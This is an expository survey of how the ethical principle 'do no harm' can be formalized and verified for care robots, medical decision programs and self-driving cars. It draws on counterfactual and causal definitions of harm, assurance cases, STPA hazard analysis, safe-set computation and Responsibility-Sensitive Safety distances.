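Ethicists call the duty to do no harm non-maleficence and the duty to help beneficence. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, examined what non-maleficence would require of healthcare robots. They argue that doctors and nurses may not hand a task to a robot that would ignore the duties they themselves have, so a care robot must follow at least the duty of non-maleficence, though they found that duty much harder to specify than it first appears.

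The limits of a robot's responsibility are hard to define. A robot that can't climb stairs can't be responsible for preventing a fall on the floor above, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it can hear the fall. An omission can also count as a cause of harm if the robot has already started the task. Hutler and colleagues hold that a surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient has caused the infection that follows, rather than merely allowed it. Lindner's "do no harm" leads to the same conclusion if the robot put the sponge in, because skipping that step would have avoided the infection. It leads to a different conclusion if a nurse put the sponge in and the robot's only task was to take it out.

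Designers also have to decide which effects count as harms. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into someone's toe hasn't harmed her, according to Hutler and colleagues, but a cleaning robot that knocks away an old person's walking stick may injure him seriously. They also count emotional, financial and reputational harm, and note that elderly people become as attached to robotic pets as to real animals. One of them is building what they call a harm ontology, a network that links features of objects to the people they could hurt. A small object is a hazard to a toddler who might swallow it, but not to most adults. V therefore can't be a label on objects or places alone, because it also depends on who is present and what they choose to do. The robot might have to stop the toddler, but a competent adult has a right to take risks.

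Surgery is the hardest case for the formal principles because the operation depends on wounding the patient. If the model records the incision as a lasting harm, the operation fails "do no harm", and it also fails "do no instrumental harm" and double effect because the wound is the means of reaching the organ. Hutler and colleagues avoid this result by making harm depend on the task, so in surgery a nicked artery is a harm but a proper incision is not. This seems right for surgery, but it moves the moral decision out of the principle and into the list of harmful facts. A similar exemption could make the pinch permissible under all four principles.

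### Readings in medicine, engineering and law

Official documents often mention non-maleficence but define it loosely. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) cites a review that found it, or a related principle such as safety, in 60 of 84 lists of AI principles. Few researchers have turned non-maleficence into something a program can apply. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviews 60 papers and lists only two under "do no harm", one of them by Lindner and colleagues.

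In medical ethics, as Hutler and colleagues describe it, the principle protects each patient individually. A doctor may not kill one person to save five, and should prefer the treatment least likely to cause harm even when a riskier one might achieve more. If an operation might save a patient's leg but might also injure her, non-maleficence counts against operating, and any reason to operate has to come from beneficence. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) describes the medical principle more broadly, as also forbidding a doctor to let a patient come to harm through neglect. Different states would therefore count as V under the two accounts. If a bedridden patient develops sores because nobody turned her, that is a violation on the broader account, but on the narrower one it is a violation only if someone had already taken on the task of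 turning her.

Engineers who must convince a regulator that an aircraft or a medical device is safe often write an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends this method to ethics and interprets non-maleficence as a ban on "unjustified harm". In its example of a driverless taxi service, the people considered include passengers, pedestrians, residents, human taxi drivers and the workers who build the cars. The harms range from injury and anxiety to loss of privacy, economic exclusion and environmental damage. A risk may be justified because it is small and unlikely, because those who bear it also benefit, or because the benefits override it.

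Lindner's four principles add up utilities regardless of whose they are. If the painkiller were a spray that made the woman's roommate sick instead of her, all four verdicts would stay the same. Porter and colleagues would object to the spray, because they don't allow any group to bear risk without benefit. They would probably accept both the original painkiller and the pinch, since in each case the person who is hurt also gains. But they intend their framework to support human deliberation and say explicitly that it is not a procedure for a computer to run. A verifier can't evaluate "unjustified", so it can only check the limits that people have agreed on after discussion.

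Safety engineering usually expresses those limits as risk. Porter and colleagues cite hazard and operability studies and ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, as methods that start by identifying sources of physical harm and the events that could trigger it. Engineers then reduce the risk until what remains is tolerable. Such a limit forbids exposing people to more than the tolerable risk, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A robot may violate it by swinging its tray just past the woman's head, and can comply with it even if a rare fault breaks her wrist. Porter and colleagues say it is still an open question whether there should be a limit for psychological harm, lost privacy or discrimination, and where it should lie.

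In Corrêa and Mönig's catalogue for certifying AI systems, non-maleficence becomes "safety and robustness". Safety means avoiding accidents, which the catalogue defines as harmful and unexpected results of a system designed for another purpose. By this definition, the nausea from the painkiller is not a safety problem, because the doctor expected it, nor is the robot's pinch, because it was deliberate. The safety requirements also exclude deliberate misuse by criminals, because the catalogue's only requirement for systems misused this way is to prohibit them and shut them down.

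The catalogue also has four levels of risk for whole systems rather than states, which follow the EU AI Act. At the lowest level, a failure threatens nobody, and at the next, it could cause minor injuries or inconvenience. At the high level, which includes assisted surgery, a failure could kill someone, but the system can still be certified after thorough testing and with human oversight. Only systems whose failure could be catastrophic are unacceptable. An engineer can use a care robot's high risk level to decide how carefully to test it, but still has to work out which movements to forbid.

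Article 5 of the EU AI Act uses the phrase "significant harm", which sets a threshold for how severe the harm must be. In a model with utilities, an engineer could express this by making V true only when a harmful fact's utility falls below some number. With the values used above, a threshold of −5 would exempt the nausea, the pinch and the untreated pain but still cover the man's death. A threshold of −2 would also cover the pain, and nothing in the word "significant" favours one number over the other.

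Bajgar and Horenovsky instead propose a legal foundation, in which negative rights constrain every advanced civilian AI system and take precedence over whatever goal it pursues. A negative right, such as the right to life, property or freedom from torture, protects its holder against interference, whereas a positive right entitles its holder to receive something, such as healthcare. Negative rights protect everyone, including people unconnected with the robot's task. They don't require a rescue, however, so the robot that watches the man burn infringes none of them. The pinch does interfere with his bodily security, but it may be justified, because most rights are qualified, meaning that other rights or public interests can sometimes outweigh them. A few, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute.

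To settle such questions, Bajgar and Horenovsky define a behaviour as compliant with human rights if a particular adjudication system, typically a court, would judge it to be. The AI system would learn from past cases to predict the ruling and would drop any plan the court was likely to rule against. This gives V a definite meaning without requiring anyone to define harm, and the meaning can change as the law does. It also makes a learned predictor part of the specification. An engineer could prove that the robot never carries out a plan the predictor rejects, but would have to compare predictions with real rulings to learn how often the predictor agrees with the court.

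## Harm as a comparison with what would otherwise have happened

Suppose a disease kills half of its untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of those who take it and has no effect on the other 40%, so half of that group die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, point out that both treatments have the same survival rate, yet doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, whereas treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered on their own.

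Lindner's "do no harm" also compared a plan with what would have happened if the robot had skipped part of it, but did so separately for each harmful fact. Richens and colleagues consider the person's welfare as a whole. They start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. On this account neither the painkiller nor the pinch is harmful, because doing nothing would have left the woman in pain and the man dead.

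### The same survival rate, different victims

Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients, and half of the remaining 40% recover anyway, so the survival rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The survival rate under treatment 2 is also 0.8.

To calculate harm, one also has to know how the same patients would have fared untreated. Richens and colleagues assume three hidden traits that occur independently. Half of the patients are robust, meaning that they recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient who takes treatment 1 dies only if she is resistant and not robust. But a patient who isn't robust would have died untreated too, so treatment 1 harms nobody. For treatment 2 there are four kinds of patient:

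| Robust | Allergic | Share of patients | Untreated | With treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 40% | lives | lives |
| yes | yes | 10% | lives | dies |
| no | no | 40% | dies | lives |
| no | yes | 10% | dies | dies |

Only the patients in the second row are worse off because they took the drug, so the harm is 0.1. Those in the last row also die after treatment 2, but the disease would have killed them anyway.

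### A formula for counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues calculate such comparisons with a structural causal model, a set of variables that each have an equation giving their value from their direct causes and a random term. The random terms stand for everything the model doesn't explain, such as the three hidden traits. Once they are fixed, the equations determine everything else. To work out what would have happened under a different action, they use the actual outcome to learn about the random terms, replace the action, and solve the equations again.

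Let a be the action, x the background facts, such as the patient's medical history, and y the outcome. Let ā be the default, the action with which a is compared, and U the person's utility. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default could have produced, and P is the probability of that outcome given what actually happened. The "max" counts only the cases in which the default would have been better, so one patient's gain can't cancel another's loss.

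If a patient dies after treatment 2, she must have been allergic, but her death gives no evidence about whether she was robust, so the probability that she would have lived untreated is 0.5. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die this way, the expected harm before treatment is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, as in the table.

Benefit is defined symmetrically to harm, and Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Each gains 0.3 over no treatment, so a program that maximizes survival ranks them equally. Richens and colleagues break the tie by subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the weight given to avoiding harm. With any positive λ, the program chooses treatment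 1. If only treatment 2 is available, the program gives it when 0.8 − 0.1λ > 0.5, which means λ < 3.

Harm aversion differs from the risk aversion familiar from finance. In another example from the same paper, Alice has an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. An assistant that subtracts a penalty for variance never chooses the guaranteed $10, whatever the size of the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. This penalty treats the assistant as responsible for market swings that Alice had already accepted. An assistant that subtracts a penalty for harm chooses the $10 once the penalty's weight λ is above about 12.

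### Why outcome statistics are not enough

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it scores only the action, the background facts and the outcome. They claim that for every factual objective there is some environment where the program does needless harm, meaning that it picks an action even though a less harmful one would be at least as good for the person on average.

Changing only which patients are allergic to treatment 2 illustrates their argument. If all the allergic patients would have died anyway, treatment 2 harms nobody. If they would all have survived untreated, it harms 20% of patients. A factual objective gives treatment 2 the same score in both cases, because the survival rates are still 50% untreated and 80% treated. If a third treatment also has an 80% survival rate but always harms 10% of patients, a harm-averse doctor would choose treatment 2 in the first case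 and the third treatment in the second. A factual objective makes the same choice in both cases, because the outcomes it scores are the same, so it must choose wrongly in at least one.

However, the proof has a gap because it lets the program choose between only two options, neither of which is simply the default. If the default is also available, an objective that rewards only the default never causes needless harm, since the default is never worse than itself. When the default is no treatment, a clinic following this objective would treat no one, much like the robot that never leaves its charger. The theorem is still a serious problem for any objective meant to accomplish something.

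To see how much harm aversion matters in practice, Richens and colleagues used a statistical model, fitted to data from randomized trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each dose of the antipsychotic aripiprazole. They took a dose of zero as the default. The dose with the best average improvement was 19.3 mg a day, and the dose chosen with λ = 100 was 17.3 mg. Giving up 0.2% of the improvement halved the expected harm, and giving up 2% cut it by 90%.

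These percentages describe a very small quantity. With the parameters Richens and colleagues report, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale, while the expected harm is about 0.005 points. Only about 4 patients in 1,000 would do worse than with no drug. The calculation also assumes that a patient's unexplained variation would have been the same at a dose of zero, so that it cancels out. Trials can't confirm this, because they can't observe the same patient with and without the drug at the same time.

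### When "but for" reasoning fails

The comparison with a default is a version of the "but for" test, by which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the event. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a case in which this test fails. A military drone has found two camps close together. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone can't tell which is which and bombs one to protect the refugees, but it hits the refugees' camp. If it had not dropped the bomb, the rebels would have killed the same people, so on the "but for" test the bombing harmed nobody.

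Their own definition uses a default level of utility, d, instead of a default action. An event harms a person if:

- H1: the outcome has a utility below d; and
- H2: there is an alternative to the event such that the event, rather than the alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would really have turned out at least as well as what happened (H3).

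They use a definition of "caused" by Halpern that allows some facts to be held as they actually were while imagining the alternative. They work through the case of a man who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him, and the same steps apply to the drone. Suppose the model has separate variables for whether the bombs killed the refugees and whether the rebels did. The rebels did not, because the refugees were already dead. If that fact is held fixed and the bombing is removed, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths. If d is the utility of being alive, the bombing also harmed them.

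Beckers and colleagues apply the same method to a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. The self-driving car would hit the other within 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car, and d = 1. H1 holds because 0.5 is less than d. H2 holds because, if we hold fixed the fact that the two cars didn't collide, Bob would have been unhurt had his car never steered towards the fence. Steering into the fence therefore harmed him.

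If the manufacturer gave the car only two options, hitting the fence or taking no action, the harm isn't strict, because taking no action would have led to the worse crash. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved round the obstacle. If the model includes this third option and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The definition doesn't resolve the dispute, but it shows that the two sides disagree about which options belong in the model. Similarly, if the default in the burning room is that the man is alive and unhurt, the pinch harms him, but not strictly.

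Holding facts fixed can also lead to counting harm where there seems to be none. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who sees one of his soldiers drowning in a river. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and a second will shoot the soldier if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved him. But if one imagines a rescue while holding fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, the soldier lives, so the definition counts the officer's decision as a harm.

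Richens and colleagues handle cases like the drone differently. They count only some of the routes by which an action affects a person. If one ignores the bombing's effect on what the rebels did, the bombing counts as harmful. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller choose the routes that give the desired answer. The objection is fair, although the method Beckers and colleagues propose still leaves the modeller to choose the variables, the options and d.

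### How much harm, and to whom

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) extend their definition of harm to measure how much harm was done. They take the utility of the better alternative outcome or the default utility, whichever is lower, and subtract the utility of the actual outcome. If several alternatives would have been better, they use the one that gives the largest difference.

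For the two treatments, they take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every other option, including the other treatment. Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients who die after it, because it kills them before the disease can. Treatment 1 also has a death rate of 20%, and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those patients if the two treatments' effects are independent, so treatment 1 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients. Richens and colleagues find this odd, because people usually call a drug less effective, not harmful, when it fails a patient whom another drug would have saved.

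In return, Beckers and colleagues object to using no treatment as the default, because a clinic that treated nobody would then harm nobody and seem better than one that offered treatment 2. The objection holds if the clinic only minimizes harm, but Richens and colleagues weigh harm against benefit, and for λ below 3 their program ranks treatment 2 above no treatment.

When several outcomes are possible, the harm of each has to be combined, and a simple average can conflict with how people behave. Suppose a driverless car at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, and driving 20% slower halves that chance. If death is bad enough, minimizing expected harm favours the slower car, yet most people want the faster one. *Quantifying Harm* accounts for this by adjusting each probability before averaging, so that the tiny chance of a crash counts as zero. The same adjustment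 can inflate small risks that frighten people, such as terrorism. It predicts what people will accept without showing that they are right, and Beckers and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how far to follow public attitudes.

Harm to different people also has to be combined. Beckers and colleagues add it up and impose a penalty if the average harm to some identifiable group is too far above the average for everyone. They also claim that their defaults forbid a hospital from killing a healthy passer-by to save five patients with his organs. They argue that if the default is for everyone to continue in their current state of health, taking the organs harms the passer-by and leaving him alone harms nobody. But this result requires the default for the five patients to be the death they are already facing. If their default is instead to be alive in their present condition, dying without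 the organs falls below it and a transplant would have prevented their deaths, so by H1 and H2 the hospital harms all five by refusing.

### What a verifier can check

A trace property, G ¬give_2, can ban treatment 2 outright. It is a safety property, and a monitor could enforce it at the drug cabinet. But the ban would also keep the drug from the 40% of patients whom the drug would have saved.

A trace property can't forbid only the harmful deaths, at least if traces record only what people can observe. Suppose a robust patient and a non-robust patient both take treatment 2 and die the next day. Their traces are identical, so any trace property allows both or forbids both. Inside a model, an engineer can add robustness to the state and make V true when a robust patient dies after treatment 2. G ¬V is then an ordinary safety property that a model checker can test. But to define V, the engineer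 must first work out from the causal model what would otherwise have happened to each kind of patient, and no monitor in a real hospital could detect V.

The alternative is to compare runs directly. Clarkson and Schneider (2010) developed the general theory of relational properties, which they called hyperproperties. A relational property is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all traces the system can produce is one of its members. Their best-known example, from computer security, requires that secret inputs not affect what an outsider sees. Showing a leak requires comparing two runs that differ only in the secret inputs and finding that the outsider sees different results.

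For a treatment, the corresponding requirement is that for all runs π and π′,

(same_inputs(π, π′) ∧ default(π′)) → G ¬worse(π, π′).

If two runs π and π′ have the same external inputs and π′ follows the default, the patient must never be worse off in π than in π′. Here, "worse off" means that on an agreed date the patient is dead in π but alive in π′. Finite prefixes of the two runs are then enough to show a violation, so this requirement is the relational counterpart of a safety property. Treatment 1 satisfies it. Treatment 2 violates it, because a robust, allergic patient dies with the drug but survives without it. Model checkers exist for HyperLTL, a temporal logic that can refer to several traces at once.

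The formula captures the definition by Richens and colleagues only if the engineer models the default and the inputs correctly. A machine that always gives treatment 2 never produces a run without treatment, so on its own it satisfies the formula trivially. The engineer has to add a second machine that follows the default and compare the two. The external inputs must cover everything that affects the patient independently of the machine, including hidden traits, and leave out whatever the machine influences. If the woman in the house steps back because the robot's tray is moving, her step should not be an input, because copying it into the run where the tray stays still would make her step back for no reason.

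Even with a good model, the formula only shows whether harm is possible. A drug that harmed one patient in a million would violate the formula, just as treatment 2 does, so limiting the harm to 0.1 also requires probabilities.

The drone remains a problem because the refugees die in both runs. The definition by Beckers and colleagues depends on a third run, in which the drone holds its fire and the rebels kill nobody. The model never produces that run, since its rebels attack whenever the refugees are still alive. A checker would have to alter the model and search through the facts it might hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues proved that deciding whether an event caused harm in their sense is DP-complete, so it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. They expect most models of harm to be small enough for this not to matter. Richens and colleagues doubt that, because even their simple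 drug model has infinitely many possible doses.

### Who sets the default

Neither definition specifies the default, and whether an action counts as harm often depends on the default. For a passer-by with no duty to the patient, Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default, so if he does not give her treatment 1, he fails to help her but does not harm her. For a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1, the default is treatment 1. A doctor who does nothing therefore harms the 30% of patients who are neither robust nor resistant, because they die untreated and would have lived with the drug.

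Suppose instead that the doctor follows a guideline that prescribes treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues argue that the obvious default is the prescribed treatment, which would make the harm zero even though the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and doesn't imply moral approval. They argue that to find out whether the drug is harmful, one should compare it with no drug, whatever the guideline requires.

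People can similarly disagree about the default utility. In *Quantifying Harm*, a patient can take medication that keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that either cures her completely or, with probability p, kills her. If the default is full health, the medication has a harm of 0.5 and the operation an expected harm of p, so minimizing harm favors the operation when p is below 0.5. If she has lived with the medication for years and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and the operation has an expected harm of 0.5p, so minimizing harm favors the medication, however small p is. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage.

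The choice of default determines whether a care robot's inaction counts as harm. Suppose the robot stays on its charger and a woman misses her medicine. The robot has not harmed her if the default is a house without a robot, but it has if the default is the nurse it replaced, who used to bring the medicine. The second default seems fairer to the woman, but someone has to choose it and write it into the specification before verification starts.

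### What the data can reveal

A perfect trial of treatment 2 would show that 50% of patients survive without it and 80% with it. These figures are compatible with any harm between 0 and 0.2, depending on how many of the allergic patients are robust. The figure of 0.1 comes from the assumption that the two traits are independent. Enrolling more patients would make the estimated survival rates more precise, but it wouldn't narrow the range of possible harm.

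Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a known causal model with no hidden common causes, and they suggest using the upper limit of the range when the model is unknown. A program that does so never accepts more harm for a given benefit than its λ allows. But the two treatments have the same survival rates, so the upper limit for treatment 1 is also 0.2, and the program can't distinguish between them. Distinguishing them requires knowing that treatment 1 either works or does nothing, which has to come from biology or from tests for the hidden traits.

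Medical statisticians disagree about whether harm in this sense should affect treatment. As *Quantifying Harm* describes the debate, Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule, which is to treat if the average effect on survival is positive. Sarvet and Stensrud agree and extend the rule to maximizing expected utility. Mueller and Pearl want to give extra weight to patients who would recover without treatment but die with it, which amounts to treating only if the probability of benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times the probability of harm. This becomes the usual rule when λ is zero. With a benefit probability of 0.4 and a harm probability of 0.1, this rule, too, allows treatment 2 only while λ is below 3.

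The usual rule has an advantage for verification, because a trial can estimate every quantity in it. An engineer who adopts Mueller and Pearl's rule has to defend a number that no trial can measure directly. But the usual rule gives no reason to prefer treatment 1, so an engineer who chooses the usual rule ignores a distinction that doctors apparently care about.

### Whether to give up on harm

Ben Bradley (2012) concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and should be replaced by better-behaved notions. Beckers and colleagues report that he considered two problems especially serious: preemption, where an event such as the bombing brings about an outcome that something else would have caused anyway, and distinguishing harm from a mere failure to benefit someone. They reply that Halpern's definition of causation solves the first and a default utility solves the second. For example,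 when Batman keeps golf clubs he had thought of giving to Robin, he harms Robin only if Robin was entitled to expect them.

Richens and colleagues concede more in their reply. They compare a thief who takes $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from taking $2, with Alice, who shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and perhaps that Alice did not, yet the two cases have the same causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that "did she harm him?" has no single answer, because one has to specify whether the question covers only the direct effect of the action or also what the action prevented.

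This comes close to what Bradley recommended. It replaces one vague word with several precise comparisons, and for each one someone must state the default and which effects count. That is an improvement for verification because an engineer can write "no patient dies who would have lived untreated" without using the word "harm". A hospital that objects to the requirement can then say whether it disagrees with "untreated" as the default or with counting only deaths.

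## From harm in the world to unsafe states of the machine

The requirement "no patient dies who would have lived untreated" is about patients, but the machine that dispenses the drug can't observe whether a patient is alive. It has a barcode reader, a drawer motor and a list of prescriptions, and a proof about its software covers only those. Every formal version of "do no harm" has this gap, because a controller only reads sensors and sends commands.

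### Assumptions about the world

The requirements engineers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson divided the problem into three sets of statements:

- The requirement, R, describes what people want to be true in the world.
- The specification, S, describes what the machine does, in terms of what it can sense and control.
- The assumptions, W, describe how the world behaves independently of the machine.

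The specification S is good enough if, together with the world model W, it entails the requirement R (W, S ⊢ R). Any proof about outcomes depends on W.

Suppose R is that the care robot's tray never hits the woman. The robot has a distance sensor, and S is that the controller cuts the tray's motor whenever the sensor reads less than 50 cm. W needs three assumptions: the sensor reads less than 50 cm whenever any part of her is that close to the tray, the tray travels at most 20 cm after the motor cuts out, and she moves less than 30 cm towards it before it stops. Given all three, the tray stops before it touches her.

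Engineers can prove S from the program and check the entailment by logic, but only observation can support W. If the woman puts on a black woollen sleeve that absorbs the sensor's beam, the sensor may read 80 cm when her arm is 10 cm away. The motor then keeps running, as S allows, and the tray hits her. The proof is correct and the machine still satisfies S, but W is false in this house, so the proof does not rule out the harm there.

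A contradictory W is even worse, because it entails every requirement, including that the tray never hits her and that it always does. A model checker can rule out a contradiction by finding a trace that satisfies W.

False assumptions of this kind have destroyed aircraft and a spacecraft. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes software that blocks them until signs such as weight on the wheels and spinning wheels indicate a landing. One aircraft's wheels slid on the water on a very wet runway, so the pilots couldn't activate the reversers and the aircraft ran off the end. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev touched down so softly in a crosswind that the weight switches didn't activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forward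 until it hit a highway embankment.

The two halves of the requirement rest on different assumptions. Keeping the reversers off in the air depends on the signs appearing only on the ground, while making them available after landing depends on the signs always appearing there. Only the second assumption was false, so the software met the prohibition in both accidents.

The first kind of assumption was false for the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the engines as soon as sensors in the legs signalled a landing, but unfolding the legs produced false signals. The software requirements left out this known effect, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface.

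Leveson and Thomas use these cases to argue that accidents can happen even when every component meets its requirements. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work to AI and repeats her observation that accidents often occur when a controller's internal model doesn't match the process it controls. Dobbe discusses a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the highway. US investigators found that the system was neither designed nor able to identify such a lorry. A proof that the car brakes for every obstacle its vision system reports would have remained valid despite the crash.

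Simulations have the same problem, since a simulator is another version of W. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 participants and lists modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the main challenges for verification. One of its case studies has 20 formal requirements for a robot arm that grasps space debris. Some of these requirements seemed satisfied in simulation, but tests on a physical robot exposed gaps.

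### From losses to constraints

Hazard analysis identifies the machine states that can lead to harm. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), as taught in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, a loss is anything that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, pollution or a leak of private data. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are unfavourable enough. A safety constraint is a condition that the system must satisfy to prevent a hazard.

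The distinction between losses and hazards depends on what designers can control. Whether a release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on where people live. The plant's designers can't change these, but they can prevent the release, so the release is the hazard. For verification, this means that V can label hazards, which are states of the machine, instead of deaths.

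The handbook's main example is an aircraft on the ground, for which the analysis runs from a loss down to a single switch:

| Step | Result for the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Loss | People die or are injured |
| Hazard | The aircraft gets too close to other objects on the ground |
| Narrower hazard | It slows down too little after landing |
| Constraint | It must slow down within a set time of landing, at a set rate or faster |
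| Responsibility | The brake control unit applies the brakes automatically on landing |
| What the unit must know | Whether the aircraft has landed |
| Feedback | Weight-on-wheels switches |

The last row contains the same kind of switch that failed to activate in Moscow. STPA doesn't remove the assumptions in W, but it shows which constraint depends on which assumption. In its final step, analysts look for ways that missing or incorrect feedback could defeat the constraint. Leveson, who developed STPA, reports that in every comparison so far it found all the causes that older methods found and more, but no such analysis can guarantee that its list is complete.

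Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists four ways a control command can lead to a hazard: it is not given when needed, it is given when it causes a hazard, it is given too early, too late or out of order, or it is stopped too soon or continued too long. Each leads to a constraint with standard wording, such as "shall not provide" or "shall provide within F seconds". For the aircraft's brakes, one constraint requires braking soon after landing, and another forbids braking during take-off once the aircraft has passed the speed at which the pilots are committed to flying.

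Much of the ethical judgment goes into the first rows. Stakeholders choose the losses, which in the handbook's examples include the loss of customer satisfaction. Choosing the hazards in the next row also takes judgment, because the definition of a hazard isn't enough to identify them. Leveson and Thomas point out that an aircraft in flight could lead to a loss in a bad enough environment, but they don't count flight as a hazard, because aircraft are built to fly. Analysts therefore accept some dangerous states so that the machine can serve its purpose. The "set time" and "set rate" also need numbers, which the handbook doesn't give.

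### States from which harm is unavoidable

A controller that checks its commands one at a time needs more than a correct list of harmful states. Suppose a robot is rolling towards a staircase. Let d be the number of floor tiles left before the edge and v the robot's speed, from 0 to 3 tiles per step. In each step, the controller can change v by at most 1, and the robot then moves v tiles. If fewer than v tiles are left, it falls.

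With d = 2 and v = 3, the robot is still on the floor, but it can no longer avoid falling. If it brakes as hard as it can, its speed drops to 2 and it reaches the last tile, with d = 0. Braking again reduces its speed to 1, and it goes over the edge. To find all such states, an engineer can work backwards:

1. Start with every state in which the robot is on the floor.
2. Remove each state from which no command is certain to keep the robot inside the remaining set.
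3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to remove.

The first pass removes three states, written as (d, v): (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 3). The second removes (2, 3), because braking leads to (0, 2), which the first pass removed, and any other command leads over the edge. The third pass removes nothing. The remaining states are those in which d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. They form a safe set: from each of them, at least one command leads to a state in the set, so the controller can stay inside forever.

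If a model checker proves G ¬fallen for the complete program, the ban on falling is sufficient, because the program never enters the four removed states, each of which leads to a fall. But a monitor that blocks only commands leading directly to a fall would let the robot enter (2, 3), where no later command can prevent the fall. An inductive proof has the same problem, because "the robot has not fallen" can be true now and false two steps later, whatever the controller does. Both the monitor and the proof need the stronger condition d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, so V should cover the four states as well as the fall.

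This procedure can also remove every state. This happens if the hazard, instead of the stairs, is a woman who may step towards the robot at any time in a corridor where it can't back away. Each pass removes more states until none remain, because she can always walk into the robot. An engineer then has to assume limits on what she will do or change what counts as a violation, for example by counting contact only while the robot is moving.

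### The duty of care as a formula

Driving presents the same difficulty. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot guarantee that no other car will hit it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the self-driving technology company Mobileye, conclude that a car that had to avoid all such situations would never leave the parking lot. They propose a weaker requirement, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), under which a car must never cause an accident but may be involved in one.

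RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted it to match human judgment, allow normal driving and permit a proof. They started from five rules: don't hit a car from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

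For the first rule, they calculated how much distance a car needs behind another. In the worst case, the front car brakes suddenly while the rear car is accelerating, and the rear car takes some time to respond. The minimum safe distance is

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 a_rear) − v_f² / (2 a_front)},

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a_acc is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, a_rear is the least braking it then applies, and a_front is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

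Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a_acc = 2 m/s², a_rear = 4 m/s² and a_front = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 m to stop, for a total of 81.5 m. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The rear car must therefore keep a distance of at least 81.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

If a_front is 6 m/s² instead, the front car needs 33.3 m to stop and the safe distance falls to 48.2 m. The parameter describes only what the rear car may assume about the front car's braking, so it can change while the front car's brakes stay the same. If the rear car keeps 48.2 m but the front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car responds as slowly as the model allows, the rear car hits the front car at about 8 m/s (29 km/h).

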